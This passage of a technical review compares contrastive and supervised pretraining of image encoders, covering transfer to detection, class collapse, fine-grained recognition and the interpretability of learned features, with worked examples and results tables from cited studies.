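Contrastive pretraining was clearly ahead only on VOC, by about two points, and supervised pretraining was level or slightly ahead elsewhere. Doubling the length of supervised pretraining raised its VOC score to 47.7, still 0.8 points behind contrastive pretraining. This comparison favors supervised pretraining, because longer contrastive pretraining also improved detection. Contrastive pretraining also depended much more on augmentation. With mirror flips as the only augmentation, it scored 32.3 on VOC, against 43.4 for supervised pretraining.

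### Pretraining on faces

Zhao and colleagues then changed the pretraining images. If detectors benefit from knowledge of object categories, pretraining on faces should be of little use for finding bicycles and sofas. These are the VOC scores:

| Pretraining images | Number of images | Labels | Contrastive | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | Object class | 48.5 | 46.2 |
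| A tenth of ImageNet | 128,000 | Object class | 45.5 | 42.4 |
| Places | 2.4 million | Type of scene | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| CelebA faces | 163,000 | Person's identity | 45.3 | 37.5 |
| Synthia, computer-generated streets | 365,000 | Class of each pixel | 37.4 | 40.2 |

The face collection is small, so the fairest comparison is with a tenth of ImageNet. Pretraining on faces instead of that subset lowered the contrastive network's score by 0.2 points and the supervised network's by 4.9. On COCO detection and Cityscapes, the same change lowered the contrastive network's score by a little over one point.

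Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly transfers low-level and mid-level features, such as textures and simple shapes. The result for the computer-generated streets supports this, because contrastive pretraining on them did worse than on ImageNet even for Cityscapes, which also shows streets (75.6 against 78.6). The unnatural textures of rendered pictures could explain the gap, though these pictures may also be less varied than photographs.

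The conclusion holds for this test, where fine-tuning adjusted every layer on thousands of labelled images and could supply missing knowledge of categories. It doesn't extend to frozen encoders. A linear probe recognised ImageNet classes with 58.9% accuracy when the encoder had contrastive training on a tenth of ImageNet, but only 40.1% when the encoder was trained on faces.

It also agrees with Grigg and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of training produce similar representations in the intermediate layers. If those layers matter most for transfer, the two should transfer about equally well, as they do on COCO and Cityscapes. The VOC gap and the large loss from identity labels need a further explanation.

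Labels can also help a great deal when they match the new task. Pretraining on COCO's 118,000 images gave a VOC score of 53.3 with COCO's labelled boxes and 46.1 without labels.

### Loose boxes and missing regions

When a predicted box needed only 50% overlap with the true box to count, both ImageNet networks scored 76.8 on VOC. At 75%, the contrastive network scored 52.7 and the supervised one 48.9. The supervised network was therefore about as good at finding and naming objects but worse at placing the boxes. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the false detections by cause, and badly placed boxes made up a larger share after supervised pretraining than after contrastive pretraining.

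Researchers examined what a contrastive encoder (MoCo) and a supervised encoder had discarded by trying to rebuild pictures from each encoder's final feature map before any fine-tuning. They trained a second network to generate a picture whose features nearly matched the original's. Pictures rebuilt from contrastive features were fairly complete, with objects at the right size and position, but the hues were often wrong, as one would expect after training with colour distortion. Those rebuilt from supervised features lacked large regions. Over 1,000 images, the average perceptual distance from the original, measured using another network's features, was 5.59 for MoCo and 6.43 for the supervised encoder.

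Zhao and colleagues infer that supervised training concentrates on the parts of an object that best identify its class and loses the rest. This is plausible because a dog's face may be enough to tell it from a car, while telling one dog photograph from a million other pictures can draw on the whole image. The evidence linking this loss to the loose boxes is indirect, because fine-tuning might restore the missing regions and Zhao and colleagues did not reconstruct images from the fine-tuned networks.

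### A supervised loss that never pulls a class together

If supervised pretraining does harm by making all the images of a class alike, it should help to use labels without that pressure. Zhao and colleagues proposed a loss they call Exemplar, which uses labels only to remove same-class images from the negatives:

$$\ell_{\text{Exemplar}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

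The positive is still another view of the same image, so nothing in the formula pulls two birds together.

| Pretraining | ImageNet, linear probe | VOC | COCO detection | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 48.5 | 38.7 | 78.6 |
| Exemplar | 68.9% | 48.8 | 39.4 | 78.8 |
| Supervised | 77.3% | 46.2 | 38.9 | 78.8 |

Exemplar did better than MoCo v2 on every task, but the gains were small and the two methods used different settings. Exemplar used about a million stored negatives and a temperature of 0.1, while MoCo v2 used 65,536 and 0.2. With a million negatives in both cases, removing same-class images from the negatives raised ImageNet accuracy by 2 points at a temperature of 0.1 but by only 0.1 points at a temperature of 0.2. The nearest negatives count most at low temperatures, so removing those of the same class matters more.

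Exemplar is nearly the same as NSCL, the loss that Luthra and colleagues analysed in 2025. NSCL leaves the positive out of the denominator. With the same temperature and negatives, the two losses for an anchor are related by

$$\ell_{\text{Exemplar}}=\log\left(1+e^{\ell_{\text{NSCL}}}\right)$$

Luthra and colleagues proved that NSCL is lowest when every class has collapsed to a point. The same is true of Exemplar, even though Zhao and colleagues chose it to preserve variation within classes. An anchor's Exemplar loss is log(1 + eˣ), where x is its NSCL loss. This function is increasing and convex, so the average Exemplar loss cannot be lower than the function's value at the average NSCL loss. The two are equal when all anchors have the same NSCL loss, as they do after collapse.

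Trained networks fall well short of that ideal. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Exemplar removes only about one negative in a thousand, but it probably groups classes more tightly than MoCo. In Luthra and colleagues' plots of mini-ImageNet, classes are tighter and better separated after NSCL training than after label-free training, and their measurements of class spread agree. Zhao and colleagues did not measure spread, so their results do not establish that preserved variation caused the gains. Exemplar may preserve more variation than cross-entropy, but it probably preserves less than MoCo and still improved on it.

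They found a similar advantage for Exemplar on new classes. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on 64 mini-ImageNet classes and then fitted a linear classifier to five labelled images of each of five new classes. Accuracy on the new classes was 74.5% after supervised training, 73.3% after MoCo v2 and 77.2% after Exemplar. On the original 64 classes, supervised training was the most accurate at 83.6%, followed by Exemplar at 79.9% and MoCo v2 at 75.3%.

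The results for faces were different. Zhao and colleagues pretrained networks on celebrity photographs and fine-tuned them to locate five points on a face. The average error was 6.3% of the distance between the eyes after pretraining on identities, and 5.8% after pretraining with either MoCo v2 or Exemplar. A person's identity is almost unrelated to their pose, so the labels gave no advantage over label-free training here.

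### From broad classes to finer ones

A more direct test of lost variation is to train an encoder on broad labels and then measure how well its representations distinguish the classes within them. In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on CIFAR-10 pictures labelled only as animals or vehicles. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe to the ten original classes. They repeated the test on other datasets.

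| Dataset (broad → fine classes) | Label-free contrastive | Supervised contrastive | Their combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2 → 10) | 77.6% | 51.8% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 → 100) | 60.5% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (67 → 200) | 44.9% | 43.9% | 49.6% |

Supervised contrastive training, which uses Khosla and colleagues' loss, scored nearly 26 points lower than label-free training when there were only two broad classes, but just one point lower when there were 67. More detailed labels train the network to ignore less variation. Even the 51.8% accuracy is far above what full collapse would give, where the encoder retained only the difference between animals and vehicles. A classifier could then only guess among six animals or four vehicles, which would give 20% accuracy on the ten classes.

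Chen and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, adding a loss term that pushes images of the same class apart, isn't enough by itself because two animal pictures could swap positions without changing the loss, as in Wang and Liu's thought experiment. Chen and colleagues' version of the term relies on augmentation to keep similar pictures together, and removing the augmentation lowered accuracy by 35.4 points.

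With this term, accuracy rose to 77.1% on CIFAR-10, about level with label-free training, and to 58.7% on CIFAR-100, slightly below it. The full method also adds features from an autoencoder. On its own, the autoencoder, which also learned the broad labels, reached 62.9% on CIFAR-100, so much of the full method's lead on that dataset comes from features preserved by training to reconstruct images.

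### How much variation to keep

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out when such a mixture avoids collapse. They criticise the extra term in *Perfectly Balanced* because, on its own, it is lowest when images of the same class are farther apart than images of different classes. They recommend the ordinary label-free loss instead:

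$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label-free}}$$

For m equal classes with many images each, the best arrangement keeps some variation within classes only if

$$\alpha>\frac{m}{m-1+\exp\left(\frac{m}{(m-1)\tau}\right)}$$

With ten classes, the minimum share for the label-free loss is 80% at a temperature of 0.9, 55% at 0.5, and less than 0.1% at 0.1. The proof assumes that representations can move freely and have nearly as many dimensions as there are images. But Lee and colleagues found that the predicted variation closely matched that of CIFAR-10 encoders whose projection heads had only 128 outputs.

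Total collapse is easy to avoid at low temperatures, and the practical question is how much variation to keep. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders on 100 ImageNet classes at a temperature of 0.1 and fitted linear probes for 11 other datasets. Because the representations have length 1, the variance within classes and the variance between classes sum to at most 1.

| Label-free share α | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on 11 datasets | Dog breeds | Food |
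|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% | 60.7% | 62.7% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1% | 46.2% | 62.0% |

Moderate variation gave the best average, but it was only about one point above that of the nearly collapsed encoder. Removing the labels lowered the average by five points. Collapse looks less harmful here than in the test with animals and vehicles, partly because a hundred classes preserve more distinctions than two. Lee and colleagues also measured variance after the projection head but fitted the probes before it, where more variation may remain.

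Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, showed why combining coarse-label supervision with contrastive learning can work better than either alone. They trained encoders on 17 broad groups of living things, each containing four finer classes, and tested them with one labelled image per class.

| Training | Which of 17 groups | Which finer class, within one group | Which of 68 finer classes |
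|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | 81.4% | 37.0% | 33.8% |
| Group labels, with a head discarded afterwards | 50.8% | 46.6% | 37.4% |
| MoCo v2 | 27.4% | 47.7% | 18.6% |
| Group labels and contrastive loss | 84.3% | 48.8% | 45.1% |

MoCo was better than ordinary supervised training at telling apart the four finer classes within each group, but poor at telling the groups apart. Choosing among all 68 classes requires both. Adding a projection head to supervised training and discarding it afterwards removed most of MoCo's advantage within groups, so some of the variation that labels seem to destroy survives in earlier layers.

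The combined method keeps the two losses from conflicting. Cross-entropy pulls each image towards a direction that represents its group. The contrastive loss compares only the angles of images around that direction, so it can separate the finer classes without pushing them out of the group.

### Species that look alike

Label-free training does well in these tests because the finer classes often differ visibly, but it has done much worse when classes differ in small details. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, trained ResNet-50 encoders on several large datasets. On iNat21, which has 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, a linear probe scored 50.6% with SimCLR and 76.9% with supervised features. On ImageNet, the scores were 64.7% and 71.1%. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also trailed supervised training by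 about 25 points on iNat21, so repulsion between lookalikes can't fully explain the gap.

Cole and colleagues then scored the same predictions at broader levels of classification. SimCLR and supervised training performed about equally well at the level of kingdoms, such as plants and animals, but the gap between them widened as the categories narrowed towards species. They suggest that contrastive learning groups images by "overall visual similarity", because subtle features are rarely needed to tell two photographs apart.

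Part of the widening gap would occur with any weaker encoder, because mistaking one oak for another counts as an error at the level of species but not at the level of kingdoms, where almost every prediction is right. The gap on iNat21 is still strikingly large, and the suggested cause is consistent with the experiments on feature suppression. But SimCLR does use some fine detail, since halving the resolution of its pretraining images lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 15 points, far more than for supervised training.

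Augmentation could also be responsible, since recolouring may hide the colour of a petal. Cole and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, because SimCLR also fell behind on ImageNet's finer classes, and its augmentations were chosen for ImageNet. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, tested the effect on 4,271 plant species. They trained small ResNet-18 encoders and classified new photographs by their nearest neighbours:

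| Training | Augmentations besides crops and flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | None | 3.70% |
| SimCLR | Colour changes, greyscale, blur, solarisation | 9.70% |
| SimCLR | Colour changes, greyscale, blur | 9.96% |
| SimCLR | Colour changes, fewer colour levels, rotation and stretching | 10.35% |
| Supervised contrastive | None | 10.61% |

Augmentations designed for plants raised accuracy by less than a percentage point over the usual ones. Adding blur back to the plant version lowered accuracy to 8.76%. The supervised encoder was trained with only crops and flips, and better augmentations might have raised its accuracy too, so its result isn't the upper bound that Moummad and colleagues take it to be.

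The choice of training images probably mattered more. Moummad and colleagues used SimDINOv2, a self-distillation method, to train larger encoders on 1.1 million plant photographs. With one labelled image per class, their largest encoder identified plants in the Pl@ntNet test with 77.4% accuracy, compared with 35.6% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet. A smaller supervised plant model reached 72.9%. The ImageNet encoder was trained without the plant augmentations, so the images don't account for all of the 42-point difference, but augmentation had a tiny effect by comparison in the SimCLR test. Supervised training still did better on plant diseases, with 38.8% compared with 31.2%.

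### When grouping by looks helps

Grouping images by visual similarity should help when the new task depends on visual information that the pretraining labels don't capture, such as an object's full extent, a face's pose or a more specific class. It should hurt when the new classes differ only in details that are small compared with differences in lighting, pose and background. The effect should be largest with a frozen encoder and few labels, because fine-tuning can change which information the encoder discards.

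Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, provide more controlled evidence for this rule. They pasted photographs of objects onto backgrounds and altered them in known ways, such as rotation, recolouring or blurring. They then trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether the training alterations matched those in the new task. Learning to ignore the right alterations often mattered at least as much as the amount of data or the architecture, and learning to ignore the wrong ones could hurt performance. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) gives the same warning about contrastive augmentations.

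Lee and colleagues' 2025 results fit the rule fairly well. Label-free training scored four points higher than purely supervised training on food and sixteen points lower on dog breeds. ImageNet has labels for many dog breeds and few dishes, although these encoders were trained on only 100 of its classes.

A network pretrained without labels also did better at labelling every pixel in outdoor scenes, a task that requires finding the full extent of each object. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) reports scores of 74.68% for a DINOv3 encoder with 840 million parameters and 66.05% for a supervised network with 3 billion. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the type of pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

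Fine-tuning seems to reduce the differences. In *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), a fine-tuned supervised ImageNet network matched or beat several models pretrained on satellite images without labels at mapping floods, even with a tenth of the flood labels. Using all the flood labels reduced the standard deviation across the fine-tuned satellite models from 1.16 to 0.42 points.

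Label-free encoders have the most trouble making fine distinctions from very few labels. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) compared four frozen vision transformers of the same size on such a task, using a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a linear classifier, supervised pretraining scored 0.768 and SigLIP2, which learned from captions, scored 0.735. DINOv3 did worse with every type of classifier they tried.

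Label-free encoders can learn fine distinctions when trained on more data. The largest DINOv3 network did so on iNaturalist 2021, where SimCLR had scored only about 50%. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that EVA-CLIP, trained on more than 2 billion captioned images, did no better at fine-grained classification and retrieval than DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without captions. Small details can therefore affect which images an encoder represents as similar. For a new fine-grained task, having similar objects in the pretraining images may matter more than having labels.

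## Whether people can interpret the groups and the single features

A classifier can use an encoder's output even if nobody knows what the numbers stand for. For people to understand the encoder, the images it groups together should have something recognisable in common, and ideally each number in the representation would correspond to a property they can name. An encoder can meet one of these conditions without the other, because a group depends on all the numbers at once.

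### Learning a group from ten examples

It is easy to see why an encoder might group the bird and the airplane against the sky, even though they belong to different classes. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested whether label-free groups generally make sense to people. They applied k-means to representations from the first version of MoCo to divide ImageNet's training images into 3,000 groups. They then showed people ten images from a group and asked which of two new images belonged with them, so guessing would be right half the time. People didn't have to name the group, so the test also works for groups that are hard to describe.

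They also calculated how closely each group matched ImageNet's labels:

$$\text{purity}=1-\frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the labels in the group, which increases as the labels become more mixed. A group with a single label has a purity of 1. A purity of 0.5 means the group is as mixed as one spread evenly over about 32 classes. The table gives the share of correct answers for MoCo's groups, with ten groups in each row.

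| Purity | As mixed as an even spread over | Other image random | Other image from the most similar group | Written description instead of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 classes | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 classes | 93.8% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 classes | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 classes | 100% | 63.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 classes | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |

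When the alternative was random, people did nearly as well on groups that mix dozens of classes as on ImageNet's own classes, where they scored 99.0%. So a group can match the labels poorly and still be easy to recognise.

This is an easy test, though. A random ImageNet picture usually differs from the ten examples in many ways, so a rough impression of the group is enough. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 75% when the other image came from the group with the nearest average representation. Many groups evidently share their theme with a neighbour, partly because k-means made three groups for every ImageNet class and probably split many natural groups. Laina and colleagues report no score on the harder test for ImageNet's own classes, and people might also struggle to distinguish two breeds of terrier after seeing ten examples.

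In another version of the test, people read a short description of the group instead of seeing examples. They did about as well as with examples, except on the least pure groups, where accuracy was 11 points lower. Some of those groups are apparently easier to recognise from examples than to describe, but others were easier to identify from a description. Many of the least pure groups consisted of blurry or grainy pictures. Such a group has a clear meaning even though it has nothing to do with objects, and the phrase "low quality photo" can be a better guide to it than ten examples.

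A class label also doesn't record setting or pose. The same study examined SeLa, a label-free method that assigns images to groups as it trains. SeLa separated indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, and close-up portraits of snow leopards from full-body views. ImageNet has one label for volleyball and one for snow leopards, so a label-based score would count both splits as errors.

### Predicting a group from named concepts

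Experiments with people are slow, and they covered only 70 of MoCo's 3,000 groups. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) automated the test in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. An ordinary linear probe predicts a label from an image's representation, while their reverse probe predicts the image's group from a list of what the image shows. The list combined ImageNet's labels with the outputs of other classifiers, which recognise objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic styles.

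The score is the mutual information between the groups and the concepts, which is the amount by which the list reduces uncertainty about the group:

$$I=H(\text{group})-H(\text{group}\mid\text{concepts})$$

Suppose two groups of equal size contain only images of French horns, but only one group shows people playing them. Every image has the same ImageNet label, so the label leaves one bit of uncertainty about which group an image is in. Knowing whether the image shows a person removes that uncertainty. Laina and colleagues found a pair of French horn groups in MoCo v2 that their probe could tell apart only with the help of concepts such as "person". The type of scene separated another pair, in which one group showed volcanoes and the other showed mountains and creeks.

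The reverse probe also recognises groups defined by a combination of properties, which an ordinary probe can miss. In the earlier example of four clumps at the corners of a square, no straight line separated one diagonal pair from the other. Suppose one pair is red and the other blue, with squares on the left and circles on the right. A linear probe for colour fails, but a reverse probe can score each image for the "red square" group by giving one point for red and one for square. A red square scores 2, a blue square or red circle scores 1, and a blue circle scores 0. The same rule works for the other three groups, so the probe identifies all four perfectly.

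The next table gives the results for 1,000 groups of ImageNet training images, on a scale where 100 means the concepts determine the group completely.

| Encoder | Architecture | ImageNet labels only | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 55.9 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 67.7 | 71.5 |
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 |
| MoCo v3 | Vision transformer | – | 79.1 |
| DINO | Vision transformer | – | 81.5 |
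| Supervised | Vision transformer | – | 94.4 |

The supervised encoders score highest, but the comparison favours them because they trained on these same images and the labels they learned to predict are among the concepts in the list. Their lead confirms that they group images by ImageNet class, but doesn't show that their groups would make more sense to a person.

Adding the other concepts to ImageNet's labels raised the score by about eight points for MoCo v1 and four for MoCo v3. Scenes and materials each helped slightly more than additional object categories did for MoCo v1, but added almost nothing for MoCo v3. So MoCo v3, the newer encoder, grouped images much more by class, although it was trained without labels. This limits how far the findings about lookalikes apply to better-trained encoders.

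The result depends on which concepts are on the list. If no classifier recognises dark shapes on plain backgrounds, a group of such pictures will seem partly unexplained. The 28 points missing from MoCo v3's score could be noise, or they could reflect properties that were not on the list.

### Which picture is the odd one out?

People can also judge similarity directly. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people, who saw pictures of three different objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The pictures covered 1,854 kinds of object. An encoder's odd one out is the image that remains after pairing the two with the highest cosine similarity. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time. No method can agree more than about 67% of the time, because people often disagree with one another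 about sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

An encoder's accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to how well it agreed with people about similarity, with a correlation of 0.10. But when Muttenthaler and colleagues built a similar test from CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups, ImageNet accuracy predicted the results well. Agreeing with labels is therefore different from agreeing with people about similarity, even when the task has the same form.

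SimCLR and MoCo v2 agreed with people more than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, although those three label-free methods, which don't use negatives, were more accurate on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the closer agreement to the negatives, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the results only suggest this. Each comparison in the test uses three different kinds of object, so the test can show whether an encoder places birds nearer to airplanes than people would, but not whether it keeps all the birds together.

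Fitting a linear transformation to some of the human choices improved agreement on other images. Agreement reached 60% to 61.5% for networks trained on images with text or on a very large labelled collection. As with model stitching, much of the information was already in the representations but was weighted wrongly in the original distances. Animals and food were easy to recover, but sports equipment was harder. One possible reason is that a ball and a racket belong together because of how people use them, even though they look nothing alike.

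Supervised encoders also rely on appearance more than people do. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, collected odd-one-out choices from people and from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. They summarised each set of choices with about 70 dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round". Raters who did not know where a dimension came from judged whether it was mainly visual or mainly about meaning. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed. CLIP also had a visual bias, though a smaller one. Networks therefore differ in how much they group images by looks, and training with labels does not remove this tendency.

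### Testing one dimension at a time

A group can be recognisable without any one number in the representation having a meaning. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, examined two vision transformers of the same size, DINOv2 and one trained on ImageNet's labels. Each describes an image with 768 numbers. For each of 12 broad categories, such as birds, they counted how many of these numbers could each separate the category from other images by itself.

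They measured separation with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They used only whether a number was positive or negative. If it is positive for a share $p$ of birds and a share $q$ of other images, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+p-q}{2}$$

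An AUC of 0.70 therefore requires a difference of 40 percentage points, such as a positive number for 70% of birds and 30% of other images. If a negative number marks the category, the calculation swaps the signs.

The paper's text gives a median of 5 dimensions per category above 0.70 for DINOv2 and 12 for the supervised network, but the medians of the counts in its table are 3.5 and 13. Half of the categories are shown here.

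| Category | Test images | DINOv2 dimensions above 0.70 | Supervised dimensions above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Primate | 18 | 30 | 107 |
| Reptile | 34 | 1 | 12 |
| Bird | 38 | 1 | 8 |
| Food | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 118 | 0 | 8 |

The counts for small categories are unreliable. A dimension that is positive for a random half of all images would have the same sign for at least 10 of 11 flowers about 1.2% of the time. Of 768 such dimensions, about nine would meet this threshold by chance, and nine is the number found for DINOv2. With 38 birds or 118 dogs, almost none would meet it by chance, so the larger categories are better evidence. The supervised network also does better on these, except for food.

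But a high count doesn't necessarily mean the network has dimensions devoted to birds. If a class had collapsed to a single point, all its images would have the same sign on every dimension. On any dimension where the other images were split evenly between positive and negative, the AUC would be (1 + 1 − 0.5)/2, or 0.75, and the dimension would pass. A tightly packed class therefore gets a high count even if no dimension is specific to it. "Bird" covers many ImageNet classes, which weakens the effect, but supervised networks tend to place related classes near one another. At least part of the difference in counts may come from the familiar difference in how compact the classes are.

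The comparison also does not isolate the effect of labels, although Nalagatla and colleagues describe the training objective as the only difference between the networks. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, while the supervised network learned from ImageNet, whose classes make up the 12 categories. DINOv2 also uses self-distillation, so the result may not carry over to SimCLR or MoCo.

DINOv2's dimensions separated animals from other things much better in combination than individually. A linear classifier using all of them reached an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.978 for the supervised network. DINOv2 therefore represents the distinction well but spreads it over many dimensions.

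### Why one number need not mean anything

The contrastive loss gives an encoder no reason to devote one number to each concept. It depends only on the cosine similarities between representations, and rotating all the representations together leaves every similarity unchanged. If **R** is a rotation, then

$$(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{b})=\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

and the lengths stay the same too. An encoder with one number for the object and one for the background therefore has exactly the same loss as a rotated version in which each number mixes the two. Here is an invented example with a rotation of 45 degrees.

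| Picture | Object | Background | First number after rotation | Second number after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, sky | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Bird, ground | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Airplane, sky | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Airplane, ground | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

After the rotation, neither number stands for the object or the background. The first is high for a bird against the sky, low for an airplane on the ground and zero for the other two pictures. But the distances between pictures don't change, so each picture keeps the same neighbours. A linear probe still works, since subtracting the second number from the first gives 1.41 for both birds and −1.41 for both airplanes. So we cannot use neighbour tests or linear probes to find out whether single dimensions are interpretable.

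Rotating a supervised classifier's representations need not change its answers either, because the final layer's weights can rotate with them. So rotation explains why a single dimension need not mean anything, but not why DINOv2's dimensions did worse than the supervised network's.

In practice, a network's design limits how freely its representation can be rotated. A ResNet encoder's outputs are never negative, and most rotations would make some of them negative. SimCLR also computes its loss on the projection head's output, not the encoder's. Some directions may therefore be more natural than others, although the loss does not favor them.

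### Searching for better directions

If the meaningful directions don't line up with the individual numbers, one option is to search for them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers first applied SAEs widely to language models. The basic version computes

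$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

where **x** is the original representation, **z** lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to **x** while keeping the total activity low:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

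The image encoder stays frozen. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the representation, and there are usually several times as many features as the representation has dimensions.

The penalty on activity does not guarantee that an SAE learns the features a person would choose. In the example above, an SAE could represent a bird against the sky with a "bird" feature and a "sky" feature, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. Or it could use a single "bird against sky" feature with an activity of 1.41 (assuming all feature directions have length 1). The combined feature has the lower penalty, so an SAE with room for it will tend to learn it. This feature is easy to interpret, but anyone looking for a general bird feature will not find one.

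Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 network. They tested whether the classes that activate a feature form a complete branch of the WordNet hierarchy. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category that contains all of these classes. Ontological coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate the feature. A feature active on every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1.

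| Source of the features | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own dimensions | 61,440 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 |

The SAEs found features that random directions miss. At one late layer, 90 features had a coverage of 1 and covered more than one class. These included features for whales, for sharks and rays, for woodwind instruments and for warships. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so it learned these categories from the images.

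But these 479 features are only about one in a thousand. Some of them may be active on only a single class, which automatically gives a score of 1. The comparison with DINOv2's own dimensions is also not quite fair, because an SAE sets most of its features to zero for any given image. This makes it much easier for a feature to be active on only a few classes.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used descriptions of individual pictures instead of a hierarchy of classes. One of their datasets has 312 attributes for birds, such as wing colour or belly pattern. For each attribute, they looked for the SAE feature, or the combination of up to three features, that was active on the same pictures. Combining features helps because an SAE can split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

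They scored each match with F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activating pictures that have the attribute) and recall (the share of pictures with the attribute that activate the feature). With CLIP as the encoder, trained SAEs matched the attributes clearly better than an untrained SAE or random activity. On the bird attributes, the trained SAEs scored well below a linear probe trained on the annotations. CLIP's representation therefore contains more information about these attributes than single features or small sets of them capture.

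An existing measure, the MonoSemanticity score, rates how closely the images that activate a feature resemble one another. It hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, so this resemblance is weak evidence that a feature represents a concept learned in training.

### A good feature with a poor score

Suppose an SAE feature is active on dark shapes against the sky. A test set has 1,000 pictures, including 100 birds. Of the 1,000 pictures, 42 show a dark shape against the sky, half of them birds and half airplanes or kites. The feature is active on 40 of the 42 (20 birds and 20 other things) and on nothing else. Its scores depend on what we take it to detect. (All the numbers are invented.)

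| Taken as a detector of | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 50% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Dark shapes against the sky | 100% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Judged by class labels, this feature is a poor bird detector that scores well below 0.70, even though it detects dark shapes almost perfectly. Its ontological coverage would also be very low, because the smallest WordNet category that contains both birds and airplanes includes nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A feature active on 40 kinds of bird and 2 kinds of aircraft would have a coverage of about 4%.

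Label-based scores can therefore understate how interpretable a contrastive encoder is. This effect should be largest for encoders that group images by properties the labels don't cover, such as the colours and styles that DINO's closest pairs shared. A low score can mean either that a feature is incoherent or that no label describes it. More detailed labels help, but as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, a feature can only match an attribute that somebody has annotated.

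A high linear-probe score does not show that an encoder is organised by class, because a probe can add up hundreds of numbers that are each weakly related to the class. Olson and colleagues' linear classifier recognised ImageNet's classes with 83.2% accuracy from DINOv2's output. Yet in the smaller DINOv2 network that Nalagatla and colleagues tested, no single dimension reached an AUC of 0.70 for separating dogs from other images.

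### Reading a story into chosen images

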